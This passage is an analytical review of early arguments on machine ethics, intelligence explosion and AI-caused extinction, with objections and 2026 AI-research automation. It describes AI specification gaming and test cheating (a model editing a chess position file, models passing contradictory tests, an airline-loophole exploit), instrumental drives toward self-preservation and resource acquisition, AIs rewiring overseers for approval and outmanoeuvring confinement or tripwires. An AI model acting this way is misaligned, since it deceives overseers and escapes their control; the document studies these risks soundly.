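People lose that protection if the programmers define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind. The machine then gathers all the resources it can and fills its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running its reward signal at the highest possible number. Suppose a human body uses 100 watts and each of these minds uses one. The energy that keeps one person alive would run a hundred tiny minds, so the machine gains by taking it even if that person is already as happy as any mind can be. Muehlhauser and Helm give no such figures and do not explicitly mention the deaths, but people would die as a side effect, as in the 2010 argument.

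*Negative utilitarianism* tells an agent to minimise suffering. The machine therefore painlessly kills everyone, because suffering can't fall below zero and a world without people contains no human suffering. The killing itself serves the machine's goal, so the argument doesn't need the resource drive. Shulman's idea of keeping an AI content with a small share of resources would not help either, because this machine's goal is met by our absence rather than by resources. The machine could also reach zero by removing people's capacity to suffer, but living people might regain that capacity.

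A machine could instead try to satisfy people's desires by making the things they want actually happen. Muehlhauser and Helm expect it to rewire everyone to be perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground. A single person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world can satisfy them all, and different people's desires also conflict. If two runners both want to win the same race, the machine can satisfy at most one of them unless it makes both want to lie down instead.

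Rewiring people helps the machine only if the desires it creates are counted. Programmers could tell it to count only the desires people had before it intervened, but conflicts between desires would remain, and the machine would need some way to settle them. Muehlhauser and Helm do not regard this family of theories as hopeless, since the approach they recommend belongs to it.

### Rules and examples

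Some researchers would rather give a machine rules than a quantity to maximise. If programmers place these rules outside the machine's goal system, the rules become obstacles to its goal, as Omohundro had argued about barriers in general. Muehlhauser and Helm expect the machine to delete the code that contains the rules, or to build another machine without them. The danger to people then depends on the goal, and if the goal rewards having more energy, a rule against killing would only delay that danger.

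This assumes that the rules do not apply to a plan to remove them. Programmers could have the machine check every plan against the rules before acting, including any plan to change the rules. But the machine would then look for a plan that passed the check and still weakened the rules, and the programmers would have to foresee every such plan.

Rules *inside* the goal system are part of the machine's goals, so it has no reason to delete them. But a rule such as "Do not harm humans" requires a definition of "harm", and if the programmers define it as pain, the rule permits painless killing. Rules can also conflict, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm make a good case that the rule is hard to write, but they do not describe the world that would result. A clumsy rule that erred on the side of caution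 might leave the machine useless rather than deadly.

The remaining approach is to show the machine many cases that people have judged right or wrong, and let it work out the principles. I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion, suggested this in 1982. Muehlhauser and Helm predict that such a machine would pass its tests and later act on the wrong principle. The test cases may share a coincidental feature with the training cases, so testing wouldn't reveal the mistake. A very powerful machine will also create situations unlike any of its examples.

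They illustrate this with Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version of the story about the army's neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. They call the story canonical and omit Yudkowsky's warning that it might be apocryphal. The Dreyfus passage names no researchers, gives no date, and places the tanks in sunshine, whereas Yudkowsky's version places them under cloud. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no first-hand account of the experiment. The story is best treated as a legend, though the kind of failure it describes is real. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital an image came from, and that such networks often did worse on images from hospitals they had not seen.

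Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They leave virtue ethics, contractarianism and many others for readers to test. These untested theories matter because three of the paper's most vivid examples use a theory that gives the machine a quantity to maximise or minimise. An agent following a theory that mostly required it to leave other people alone would have no obvious reason to fill the universe with anything. Muehlhauser and Helm would presumably answer that "leave alone" is as hard to define as "harm".

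### The evidence from psychology

Thought experiments show only how people react to imagined worlds, so Muehlhauser and Helm looked for stronger evidence in cognitive science. In a study by Johansson and colleagues (2005), participants looked at two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and pointed to the more attractive one. The researchers laid the photographs face down, gave participants the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants usually failed to notice and happily explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected. One participant said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had originally chosen looked solemn.

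Later studies support this finding. Members of the same group found a similar effect with jam and tea in a supermarket in 2010, and with survey answers on moral questions in 2012. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres could no longer communicate. Researchers showed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up. When they asked why, his left hemisphere, which had not received the command, produced the explanation that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

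Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence on moral judgement has held up poorly. They write that the smell of fresh bread, a trace of foul-smelling spray and a feeling of cleanliness all significantly affect our moral judgements. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) had reported harsher judgements from people exposed to a bad smell, and Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan (2010) had reported the same from people who felt clean. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the available experiments on disgust and found a very small average effect, which disappeared once they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. A related 2008 experiment had found that cleanliness made judgements milder, but Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) failed to reproduce this with larger samples. Judging by its title, the study Muehlhauser and Helm cite for pleasant smells was about task performance and helping rather than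 moral judgement.

The last body of evidence comes from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Researchers distinguish *model-free* valuation, which favours actions that brought rewards before, from *model-based* valuation, which is based on predicting where an action will lead. Someone whose office has moved may head for the old building out of habit, then turn round after thinking about where they are going. The brain also seems to value things relative to a shifting reference point, such as whether a person already owns them. Researchers still use the broad distinction between the two systems but dispute how well the standard experiments separate them. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people given clearer instructions for one of these tasks relied mostly on model-based reasoning.

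Danaher was unsure that any of this strengthened the case against the simple remedy. His doubt seems reasonable. If people can't report their own motives accurately, engineers can't learn human values just by asking, but an engineer who wants to program a moral theory doesn't rely on such reports. A complicated mechanism can also serve a simple aim. For example, many kinds of neuron help keep body temperature close to 37°C. The photograph study is therefore better evidence that values are hard to specify than that they are complex.

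### What people would want on reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm's own proposal starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In their examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury but wishes he did. A machine might therefore aim at what people would want if they knew more and had more of the desires they wish to have. Such accounts, which philosophers call ideal preference theories, underlie the value extrapolation that the Institute's writers favoured.

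The best-known version for AI is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, from 2004, which he describes as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The machine would act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that this would allow for moral progress, remove contradictions, perhaps make human values simpler, and bring people closer together. In their example, one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and their desires may converge if both learn that neither exists. This assumes that the men would learn that, and a believer would expect a different result.

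Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge several difficulties with extrapolating values. Nobody knows which procedure to use, whose values to include, or how far those values would converge. The calculation might be impossible in practice or might do unacceptable harm, for instance if simulating people in enough detail created minds that suffered. Engineers would still have to put the result into a machine and make sure it survived the machine's self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Helm also ask how much a small error in the extrapolation would matter, which is another form of the fragility problem. Their genie test also applies, since a machine that took instructions literally would need a definition of "knew more".

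"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" suggests that model-based valuation, in which the brain chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, may contain a fairly consistent utility function that habits hide. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette on 90 of 100 occasions. An earlier method by Nielsen and Jensen (2004) treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a true preference, so it would probably conclude that he prefers to smoke. If neuroscientists could show that habit produced the 90 cigarettes, the other ten choices would be better evidence of what he values, and the conclusion would reverse. Brain research might reveal which system made a choice, but it can't settle which system should have authority. A person may be kind out of habit in ways that their calculations would not lead them to be.

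### Would a superintelligence make such a mistake?

Richard Loosemore, a scientist at Wells College, thought the Golem Genie was incoherent, although he had argued in a chapter with Goertzel in the same Springer volume that an intelligence explosion was probable. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) considers an AI that has the goal of making people happy and plans to put them all on a dopamine drip, even though its programmers protest that this isn't what they meant.

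A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probability estimates contain errors, and it has to cut its calculations short. In the story, the AI carries on despite the programmers' protest, which is strong evidence that something went wrong between "make people happy" and the drip. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, and thinks that Muehlhauser and Helm's "literalness" is a clear statement of it. An AI that knew it was fallible but acted as though it were not would contain a contradiction, and he expected it to notice this and redesign itself.

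The redesigned AI would resemble what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, so no single phrase can override the rest. He counted the roughly seven billion living humans as existing examples, and found no general intelligence of the rigid, logical kind.

The LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* contains the standard reply to the paper. The AI in the story can have all the humility about its beliefs that Loosemore wants. It listens to the programmers and concludes that they regard its goal as a mistake, but it goes ahead because its goal does not include what they intended. In the formula for expected utility, new evidence changes the probabilities $P(o\mid a)$ but not the utilities $U(o)$.

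Suppose the drip scores 100 and an ordinary happy society scores 60. If these scores depend only on how happy people are, the AI prefers the drip even after it becomes 99% sure that its programmers object. Now suppose the drip scores 100 only if the programmers really intended it, and zero otherwise. With a 99% chance that they did not, the drip's expected utility falls to 1, and the AI drops the plan. The AI understands the programmers equally well in both cases, but that understanding changes its action only if they managed to put their intentions into its goal.

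Loosemore answered that this was the behaviour his doctrine described, and that calling it a matter of goals did not make it coherent. He added that Omohundro, at the workshop where he presented the paper, had agreed that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were discussing. Another participant pointed out that Loosemore was using "infallibility" for two different things. An AI that does something foolish because it believes its conclusion is correct is making a false claim to infallibility, but an AI that sees that its programmers consider the act foolish and does it anyway is not.

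That distinction refutes the charge of contradiction, though Muehlhauser and Helm invited the charge by writing that the genie "recognizes only precise specifications", which sounds like a failure to understand. Loosemore also made the practical argument that a machine whose planning produced such bizarre results would produce them throughout its development, and would never learn enough about the world to outwit anyone. Whether he is right depends on how engineers build the machine, as the same participant told both sides. "Programs execute their code" doesn't settle the question, because a paperclip machine that crashes is also executing its code, and nobody would say its goal was to crash.

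Yudkowsky and Loosemore also disagreed about whether an AI could be made to check with its programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the longer version of his paper, Loosemore asks why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. Yudkowsky is right that the instruction "maximise approval" encourages the rewiring, and Loosemore is right that "get approval before you do anything" forbids it, at least if the AI cannot find an act that falls outside the rule.

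### Models that break the spirit of a task

Language models usually grasp what a vague request means, so they are poor examples of literalness as Muehlhauser and Helm described it. But they sometimes follow the letter of a task in a way that violates its intent, as OpenAI's o3 did in METR's tests. Researchers call this *specification gaming*.

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), by the AI safety group Palisade Research, gives another example. The researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position to give itself a winning one. GPT-4o tried such things only after the researchers told it that normal play would not work. A model might have thought this acceptable because it was told to win, so the experiment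 is weaker evidence than METR's of a gap between understanding and motive.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, removes much of that ambiguity. They gave models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by disobeying the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time on one set of tasks. Stricter wording reduced the cheating considerably in some cases, so these models respond when people state more clearly what they want.

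A model can also exploit a loophole on someone's behalf. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test in which the model played an airline's customer service agent. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, so to pass, the model had to refuse a customer's request to change a flight. Instead, it upgraded the customer to a cabin that allowed changes and then changed the flight. The model failed the test, but Anthropic considered the solution legitimate.

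These results support the reply to Loosemore on a small scale, because they show that a capable system can understand a task and still pursue something else that its training rewarded. They do not show that such a system would ignore every objection, as the Golem Genie does. Loosemore expected developers to see the odd behaviour early, and in these cases they did, because researchers could read what the models had done. They would not have that advantage with the machine Muehlhauser and Helm imagined, because nobody could correct it once it had its goal.

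## The case for an intelligence explosion, written for academics (2012)

The tests of moral theories assumed a machine that nobody could stop. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, another chapter of the same Springer volume, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) explained how such a machine might come about. They wrote for academics who might be new to the subject, and drew on economics, neuroscience and computer science.

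"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" makes three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

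### What "intelligence" means in the chapter

Muehlhauser and Salamon use "intelligence" for an agent's capacity for efficient optimisation across many domains. As a rough formula,

$$\text{intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

Intelligence here means optimisation power divided by the resources used, where optimisation power is the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in the agent's own preferences. If two machines are equally good at designing bridges, curing diseases and winning elections, but one needs half the computing time and energy, it is twice as intelligent. This definition avoids the question of whether a machine is conscious or thinks the way people do.

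The ratio measures how efficiently a machine uses its resources, but the danger to people depends on its total optimisation power, which the later steps of the argument also rely on. An inefficient machine running in a thousand data centres might be less intelligent, by this measure, than an efficient one on a single computer, and still be far harder to stop. A machine could therefore become dangerous by getting more hardware without becoming more efficient.

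Muehlhauser and Salamon prefer to look for outcomes that many different paths could lead to. They do not assume that Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) will continue, that faster computers necessarily think faster, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress will speed up.

In *The Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier abstract for the volume, Salamon and Bostrom also mention past changes in the speed of growth without resting their case on them. In early prehistory, humanity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes. They concede that this history does not show that AI will speed up growth again, only that today's pace of innovation is not guaranteed to continue.

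### Fifty-six years of tossing a coin

The first claim, about human-level AI before 2100, comes with a small model. Treat each year of research as the toss of a biased coin that comes up heads when somebody creates human-level AI. Between 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and 2012, the coin came up tails 56 times. If the yearly chance of heads was 10%, the probability of such a run is

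$$0.9^{56}\approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%, so the record is strong evidence against a chance that high. It is much weaker evidence against a lower one. With a yearly chance of 1%, a run of 56 tails has a probability of 57%, and the chance of at least one head in the 88 years from 2012 to 2100 is 59%.

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it would be a mistake to be 90% confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it would not. In the coin model, someone who is 90% sure that AI won't arrive by 2100 must put the yearly chance below about 0.12%. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive by then must put the yearly chance above about 2.6%, and a coin with a 2.6% chance of heads would still land tails 56 times in a row almost a quarter of the time. The record doesn't rule out either view, so the case for a position in between has to rest on other grounds.

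The coin model also treats each toss as independent, whereas research builds on earlier work. Computers in 1960 were so weak that early attempts may have had practically no chance of success, in which case their failure is weak evidence about the chance in 2012. The model is most useful for countering the idea that half a century of disappointment makes success in the next century very unlikely.

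### Why a human-level machine might not stay human-level

The second claim starts from the advantages of a digital mind. It could use more hardware than a human skull can hold, send signals faster than neurons do, and run faster whenever faster computers became available. Programmers, or the machine itself, could edit it and test the result. It could also follow its plans as consistently as the ideal agent of economics.

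An AI could also copy itself. When the pharmacy chain CVS improves its system for ordering prescriptions, it can copy the improvement to more than 4,000 stores. In the same way, a laboratory with one good AI researcher made of software could make as many copies as its computers could run, and each copy would start out knowing everything the original knew.

Omohundro's drive to self-improvement gives such a machine a reason to work on its own design. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine than people can. Each improvement to the AI then makes it better at producing the next one. Muehlhauser and Salamon note that "self-improvement" is a slightly misleading word, since an AI could also build a separate successor, or several AIs could design the next generation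 together.

Their second model, in a footnote, concerns what happens while people still do part of the work. Let $a$ be the share of AI design work that machines can do, measured by the time it would take people. If the machines' share takes no time at all, only $1-a$ of the work remains, and the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating the first 10% of research makes it only 1.11 times as fast. Going from 50% to 51% raises the speed-up from 2.00 to 2.04, but going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100, because that step halves the work left for people. At 100%, human speed no longer limits the process.

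If AI research resembles this model, it could speed up only modestly for years and then very suddenly. Goertzel expected gradual progress toward human-level AI to give people some warning, but in this model the pace of research would give little warning until machines could do nearly everything.

The sudden jump depends on the automated work being almost instantaneous. If the machines are only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up becomes

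$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/10}$$

which is about 8.5 at 98% automation, 9.2 at 99%, and 10 at 100%. Nothing dramatic happens in the last few steps. Training runs and chip factories also take time that no amount of clever design work removes. If these account for a fifth of the time in the whole process and nobody can shorten them, the process can never go more than five times as fast.

### From four instrumental goals to extinction

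The third claim contains the inference that matters most for human survival. Following Omohundro and Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon list four convergent instrumental goals. An advanced AI will want to preserve itself, to preserve its final goals, to improve its own rationality and intelligence, and to acquire as many resources as possible. They write that these goals suggest that "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction". The reasoning that follows has roughly these steps:

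1. Machines may become superior to us in manufacturing, harvesting resources, science, social skill and strategy.
2. We would then be in no position to negotiate with them, just as chimpanzees and dolphins cannot negotiate with us.
3. Greater intelligence would not change the machines' goals, because they would want to preserve them.
4. Unless someone specifically programs an AI to preserve what humans value, it may therefore destroy those things incidentally, including humans.

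The inference needs three further premises, which they leave largely unstated. One is that the AI's goal is *unbounded*, so that more resources always help it enough to matter. "As many resources as possible" fairly describes what a paperclip maximiser wants, but not what an AI with a satiable goal wants. Salamon had herself discussed such goals in her talk on risk-averse AIs.

Salamon and Bostrom had at least given reasons to expect AIs to optimise something. People build systems that choose the action with the best predicted result because such systems are useful, and a system that acts to increase some quantity will tend to build successors that also increase it. These are good reasons to expect powerful optimisers, but an optimiser can have a modest goal and pass it on to its successors.

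Another premise is *decisive superiority*. The machine has to be so much stronger than people that it can take what they live on without serious risk to itself, which excludes the weaker AIs that Shulman had analysed in 2010. The comparison with chimpanzees is meant to illustrate this, but chimpanzees fail to negotiate with us both because they have no language in which to make a deal and because they have no way to hold us to one. People facing a superintelligence would lack only a way to enforce the deal. Chimpanzees have also lost much of their habitat without dying out, partly because people haven't wanted all of it and partly because some people care about them. The comparison is therefore better support for a loss of control than for extinction.

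An earlier version of the chapter seems to have given a different reason. Hanson's commentary, printed in the same volume, quotes the claim that people "could not offer anything of value" that the machines couldn't produce more effectively. The printed chapter has the chimpanzees instead. Hanson probably worked from a draft, since Muehlhauser had circulated one for comments, as he announced in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*.

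The authors were right to drop that reason, because an AI that is better than people at everything can still gain by trading with them. For example, an AI might be able to make 1,000 chips or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person could make one chip or do half a repair. In the time it takes each of them to do one repair, the AI could make ten chips, but the person could make only two. If the AI gives the person five chips for each repair, both gain. As with Fox's horses, though, the person may gain too little to live on.

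The last premise is that the AI has *no concern for humans for their own sake*. Muehlhauser and Salamon come closest to stating it in their condition that nobody has specifically programmed the AI to preserve what humans value. They support it by citing the complexity and fragility of value. But an AI might acquire some concern for people without being programmed to, for instance by learning from human examples. Hibbard's argument about extinction suggests that even a rough concern could keep people alive.

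If all three premises hold, extinction follows almost directly. But the four instrumental goals don't establish any of those premises, so they don't justify the word "default".

The 2012 chapter also claims more than earlier papers did. In 2008 Omohundro used strong wording only about the drives. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues thought humans were unlikely to survive if a superintelligence found a better use for the energy they depend on. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently powerful optimiser would be "likely" to rearrange the world until it could not support human life, unless careful design prevented this. The 2012 chapter drops the condition about energy and uses "default" instead of "likely", though it softens the sentence with "suggest" and says about a page later only that an AI "may" destroy us.

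"Default" can mean the most probable outcome or the outcome if nobody takes precautions. Someone who thinks that extinction has a 90% chance without precautions, and that there is a 60% chance of precautions that would work perfectly, should put the overall risk at 36%, and so could call extinction the default in the second sense while expecting humanity to survive. The second sense fits the rest of the chapter, which discusses precautions, and on that reading the authors' view is close to that of their predecessors. But a reader who saw only the sentence containing "default" would probably take it in the first sense, and the chapter adds no new argument to the 2010 paper that would justify the claim in that sense.

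### Precautions that might only delay the danger

Muehlhauser and Salamon doubt that a superintelligence can be restrained from outside. Confinement, deterrence and tripwires (mechanisms that shut an AI down when it does something dangerous) would set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. An "Oracle AI" that only answers questions has dangers of its own. Even if one team restrained its AI, other teams would probably be close behind, and some would be less careful.

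They also reply to Goertzel's proposal for an AI nanny that would delay the intelligence explosion while people decided what they wanted. They suspect that building one would require solving nearly every problem of Friendly AI, including how to state the AI's goals precisely and keep them stable as it changes. This is plausible for a nanny powerful enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth. A weaker system that helped inspectors find hidden data centres would require much less, but it would also leave more of the work to governments.

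"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" recommends *differential intellectual progress*, which means advancing safety research faster than capabilities research so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. If that AI is Friendly and has enough of a lead, it could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one. The paper also predicts large benefits, arguing that problems such as curing cancer are ultimately a matter of being smart enough to work out how.

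### Hanson's objection: our descendants have always been strange

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the speed of an intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite that debate but decline to enter it. In his commentary on their chapter, Hanson mostly argues that their fears have little to do with machines, and he quotes their account of the danger, replacing "AI" with "descendants".

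His argument starts from three long trends. Humanity's total capacity has grown, its growth has sped up in a few large jumps (from primates to humans, then to farming and industry), and people's values have changed faster when capacity grew faster. Since lives have not become shorter, each person now sees more change than people used to. Older generations therefore have more reason to dislike the values of younger, more powerful ones. On this view, it hardly matters whether the descendants are biological or artificial.

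Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which Hanson made in reply to Chalmers. In a footnote, they say that a transition to superintelligent machines differs from earlier conflicts between generations because it might end the whole human species, not only some groups of people. They point to the right difference, but they assume what Hanson questions, that machines would treat their human predecessors much worse than past generations treated theirs.

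*2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, a forum post that reprints the commentary, argues that someone still has to show that AIs resemble our descendants in the ways that matter. One can call a computer virus or a bomb design our child, but nobody would conclude that we should treat it like one. A reader adds that successive human generations have disagreed about gods and enemies but have not typically had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents.

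That reply seems correct, and the use of "descendant" in place of "machine" helps to show why. Children usually care about their parents to some degree, for reasons of biology and upbringing that need not apply to a machine. Calling the machine a descendant therefore suggests that it cares about people, when the extinction argument assumes that it doesn't. If a descendant really cared nothing for older people, could take everything they owned without risk, and had a use for all of it, those people would be in danger even if the descendant had been born naturally.

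Hanson is more accurate when he says that Muehlhauser and Salamon are wary even of whole brain emulations, software copies of particular human brains. The printed chapter names such emulations among the systems that may have no clear "slot" for desirable goals, though a reader of the forum post thought Hanson had misunderstood. An accurate copy of a kind person would presumably still be kind at first, so the worry is about what an emulation might turn itself into. In another footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon concede that goals and intelligence may be harder to separate in early emulations, and cite Omohundro's view that AIs will converge on a strict division between the two.

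Hanson objects mainly to the remedy. He calls people who would slow all progress until they could fix the values of their successors "value totalitarians", comparing them to political totalitarians, who sacrifice growth to keep control. The plan also requires that AI with a transparent design be an early and efficient kind of AI, and that either every team agree to use good values or the first successful team stop all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and distrusts the concentration of power it would take, though he allows that it belongs among the options.

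According to the forum post, every way of building an AI gives it some values, so leaving them to chance would be no more respectful of the AI than choosing them. This answers the comparison with brainwashing but doesn't address the problem of power. A team that can stop every other AI project on Earth is dangerous if it has made a mistake about values, or if it has made no mistake but wants to rule.

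How much power one team could gain depends on how local the explosion is. Hanson describes the scenario he doubts in a later passage, which Muehlhauser (2016) posted on his website as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In that scenario, a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI software, and its system quickly pulls ahead. If capabilities instead come from many smaller innovations spread over many firms, no single AI is likely to gain decisive superiority over all the others. People might still lose out to the AIs collectively, but that would be a different argument, and it would require explaining why none of the AIs would find it worthwhile to protect people.

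### Thorstad's objection: growth slows down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. World population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

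Growth may slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and a better fisherman doesn't change what is left. Bottlenecks may also slow growth. If nine tenths of an algorithm's components become faster and the rest do not, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. This is the formula from the 2012 footnote, used for the opposite purpose. Physical limits, such as the heat a chip can withstand, are another obstacle.

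His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

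Whether those gains were small depends on the unit of measurement. On chess's Elo scale, every 400 points gained multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad could reply that nobody has shown which unit is right for intelligence, and that people who predict explosive growth ought to supply it. Muehlhauser and Salamon's ratio does not settle this, because they do not specify how to measure optimisation power.

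Thorstad then examines two defences of the hypothesis. Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who he suggested was only somewhat more capable than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have done what he did.

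Bostrom's defence, from 2014, uses an equation. Let $I$ be the intelligence of a system, $O$ the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ its recalcitrance, meaning the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

If $O$ grows in proportion to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ also falls as $1/I$, so that a smarter system is easier to improve, the right-hand side is proportional to $I^2$ and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. In the version Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

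The evidence for falling recalcitrance was that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But according to the economists Thorstad cites, keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The argument for $R=1/I$ therefore fails. If $R$ instead rises in proportion to $I$, it cancels the growth in $O$, and intelligence grows only linearly.

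However, the same figure is less discouraging than it looks. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those years, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If AIs did all the research, each doubling of their software's efficiency could let a laboratory run twice as many of them. A doubling that needed three times as much research as the last would then take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow down. One that needed 15% more would take little more than half as long, and progress would accelerate even though ideas were getting harder to find. AI software may behave quite differently from transistors, and twice as many researchers can't do twice as much if they are all waiting for the same experiments. But diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress would speed up or slow down, and Yudkowsky wrote a paper on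 the returns on cognitive investment in 2013.

Muehlhauser and Salamon could also reply that their argument never needed the growth curve Thorstad attacks. They expected AIs that could outdo humanity as a whole, but they did not predict infinite or even exponential growth. A laboratory that ran 10,000 copies of a human-level researcher at fifty times human speed would have the equivalent of half a million researchers who never slept, even if no copy were more intelligent than the first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is similarly moderate. It argues that AI capable of accelerating research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with dangers that include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

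Thorstad replies that a slower or smaller explosion makes it harder to argue that AI would cause extinction. A slower one gives other groups time to compete for power and people time to react. Less powerful AIs would have to do enormous damage by ordinary means such as hacking and money, and he notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not end humanity. He also thinks that distant threats give less reason to act now, since safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones. The first two points bear directly on the premise of decisive superiority. Half a million tireless researchers would be formidable, but showing that nobody could stop them takes further argument.

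### AI research by AI in 2026

AI companies now have machines that can do AI research, which Muehlhauser and Salamon did not have when they wrote in 2012. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that OpenAI and Anthropic have openly said they plan to use their current models to help develop their next ones.

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than having a new idea, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies.

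OpenAI published a chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents (models that write and run code on their own). Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly \$600 in late August, or about \$150,000 over a working year. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but spending does not measure research output.

Spending also doesn't measure how much of the work AI has taken over, and even a large share might speed up research less than expected. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research work instantly, the 2012 formula would give a speed-up of only $1/0.75\approx 1.33$.

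Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process one can't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If writing code had taken half of the researchers' time and Claude now did 80% of it instantly, their work would go about 1.67 times as fast, or less if the extra code took longer to check.

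According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic sees three possible futures: the trend may stall, it may continue while people keep setting the direction, or AI systems may come to build their successors entirely by themselves. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the curves show no sign of flattening. Thorstad's population example is a reason for caution, since a curve can look exponential for a long time before it levels off.

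Nine economists have tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The effect of a loop depends on the product of its elasticities.

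In a loop with two links, if AI that is 1% better makes research 0.9% more productive, and research that is 1% more productive makes the next AI 0.8% better, the product of the two effects is 0.72. A first improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.72%, then about 0.52%, and the gains total about 3.6%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

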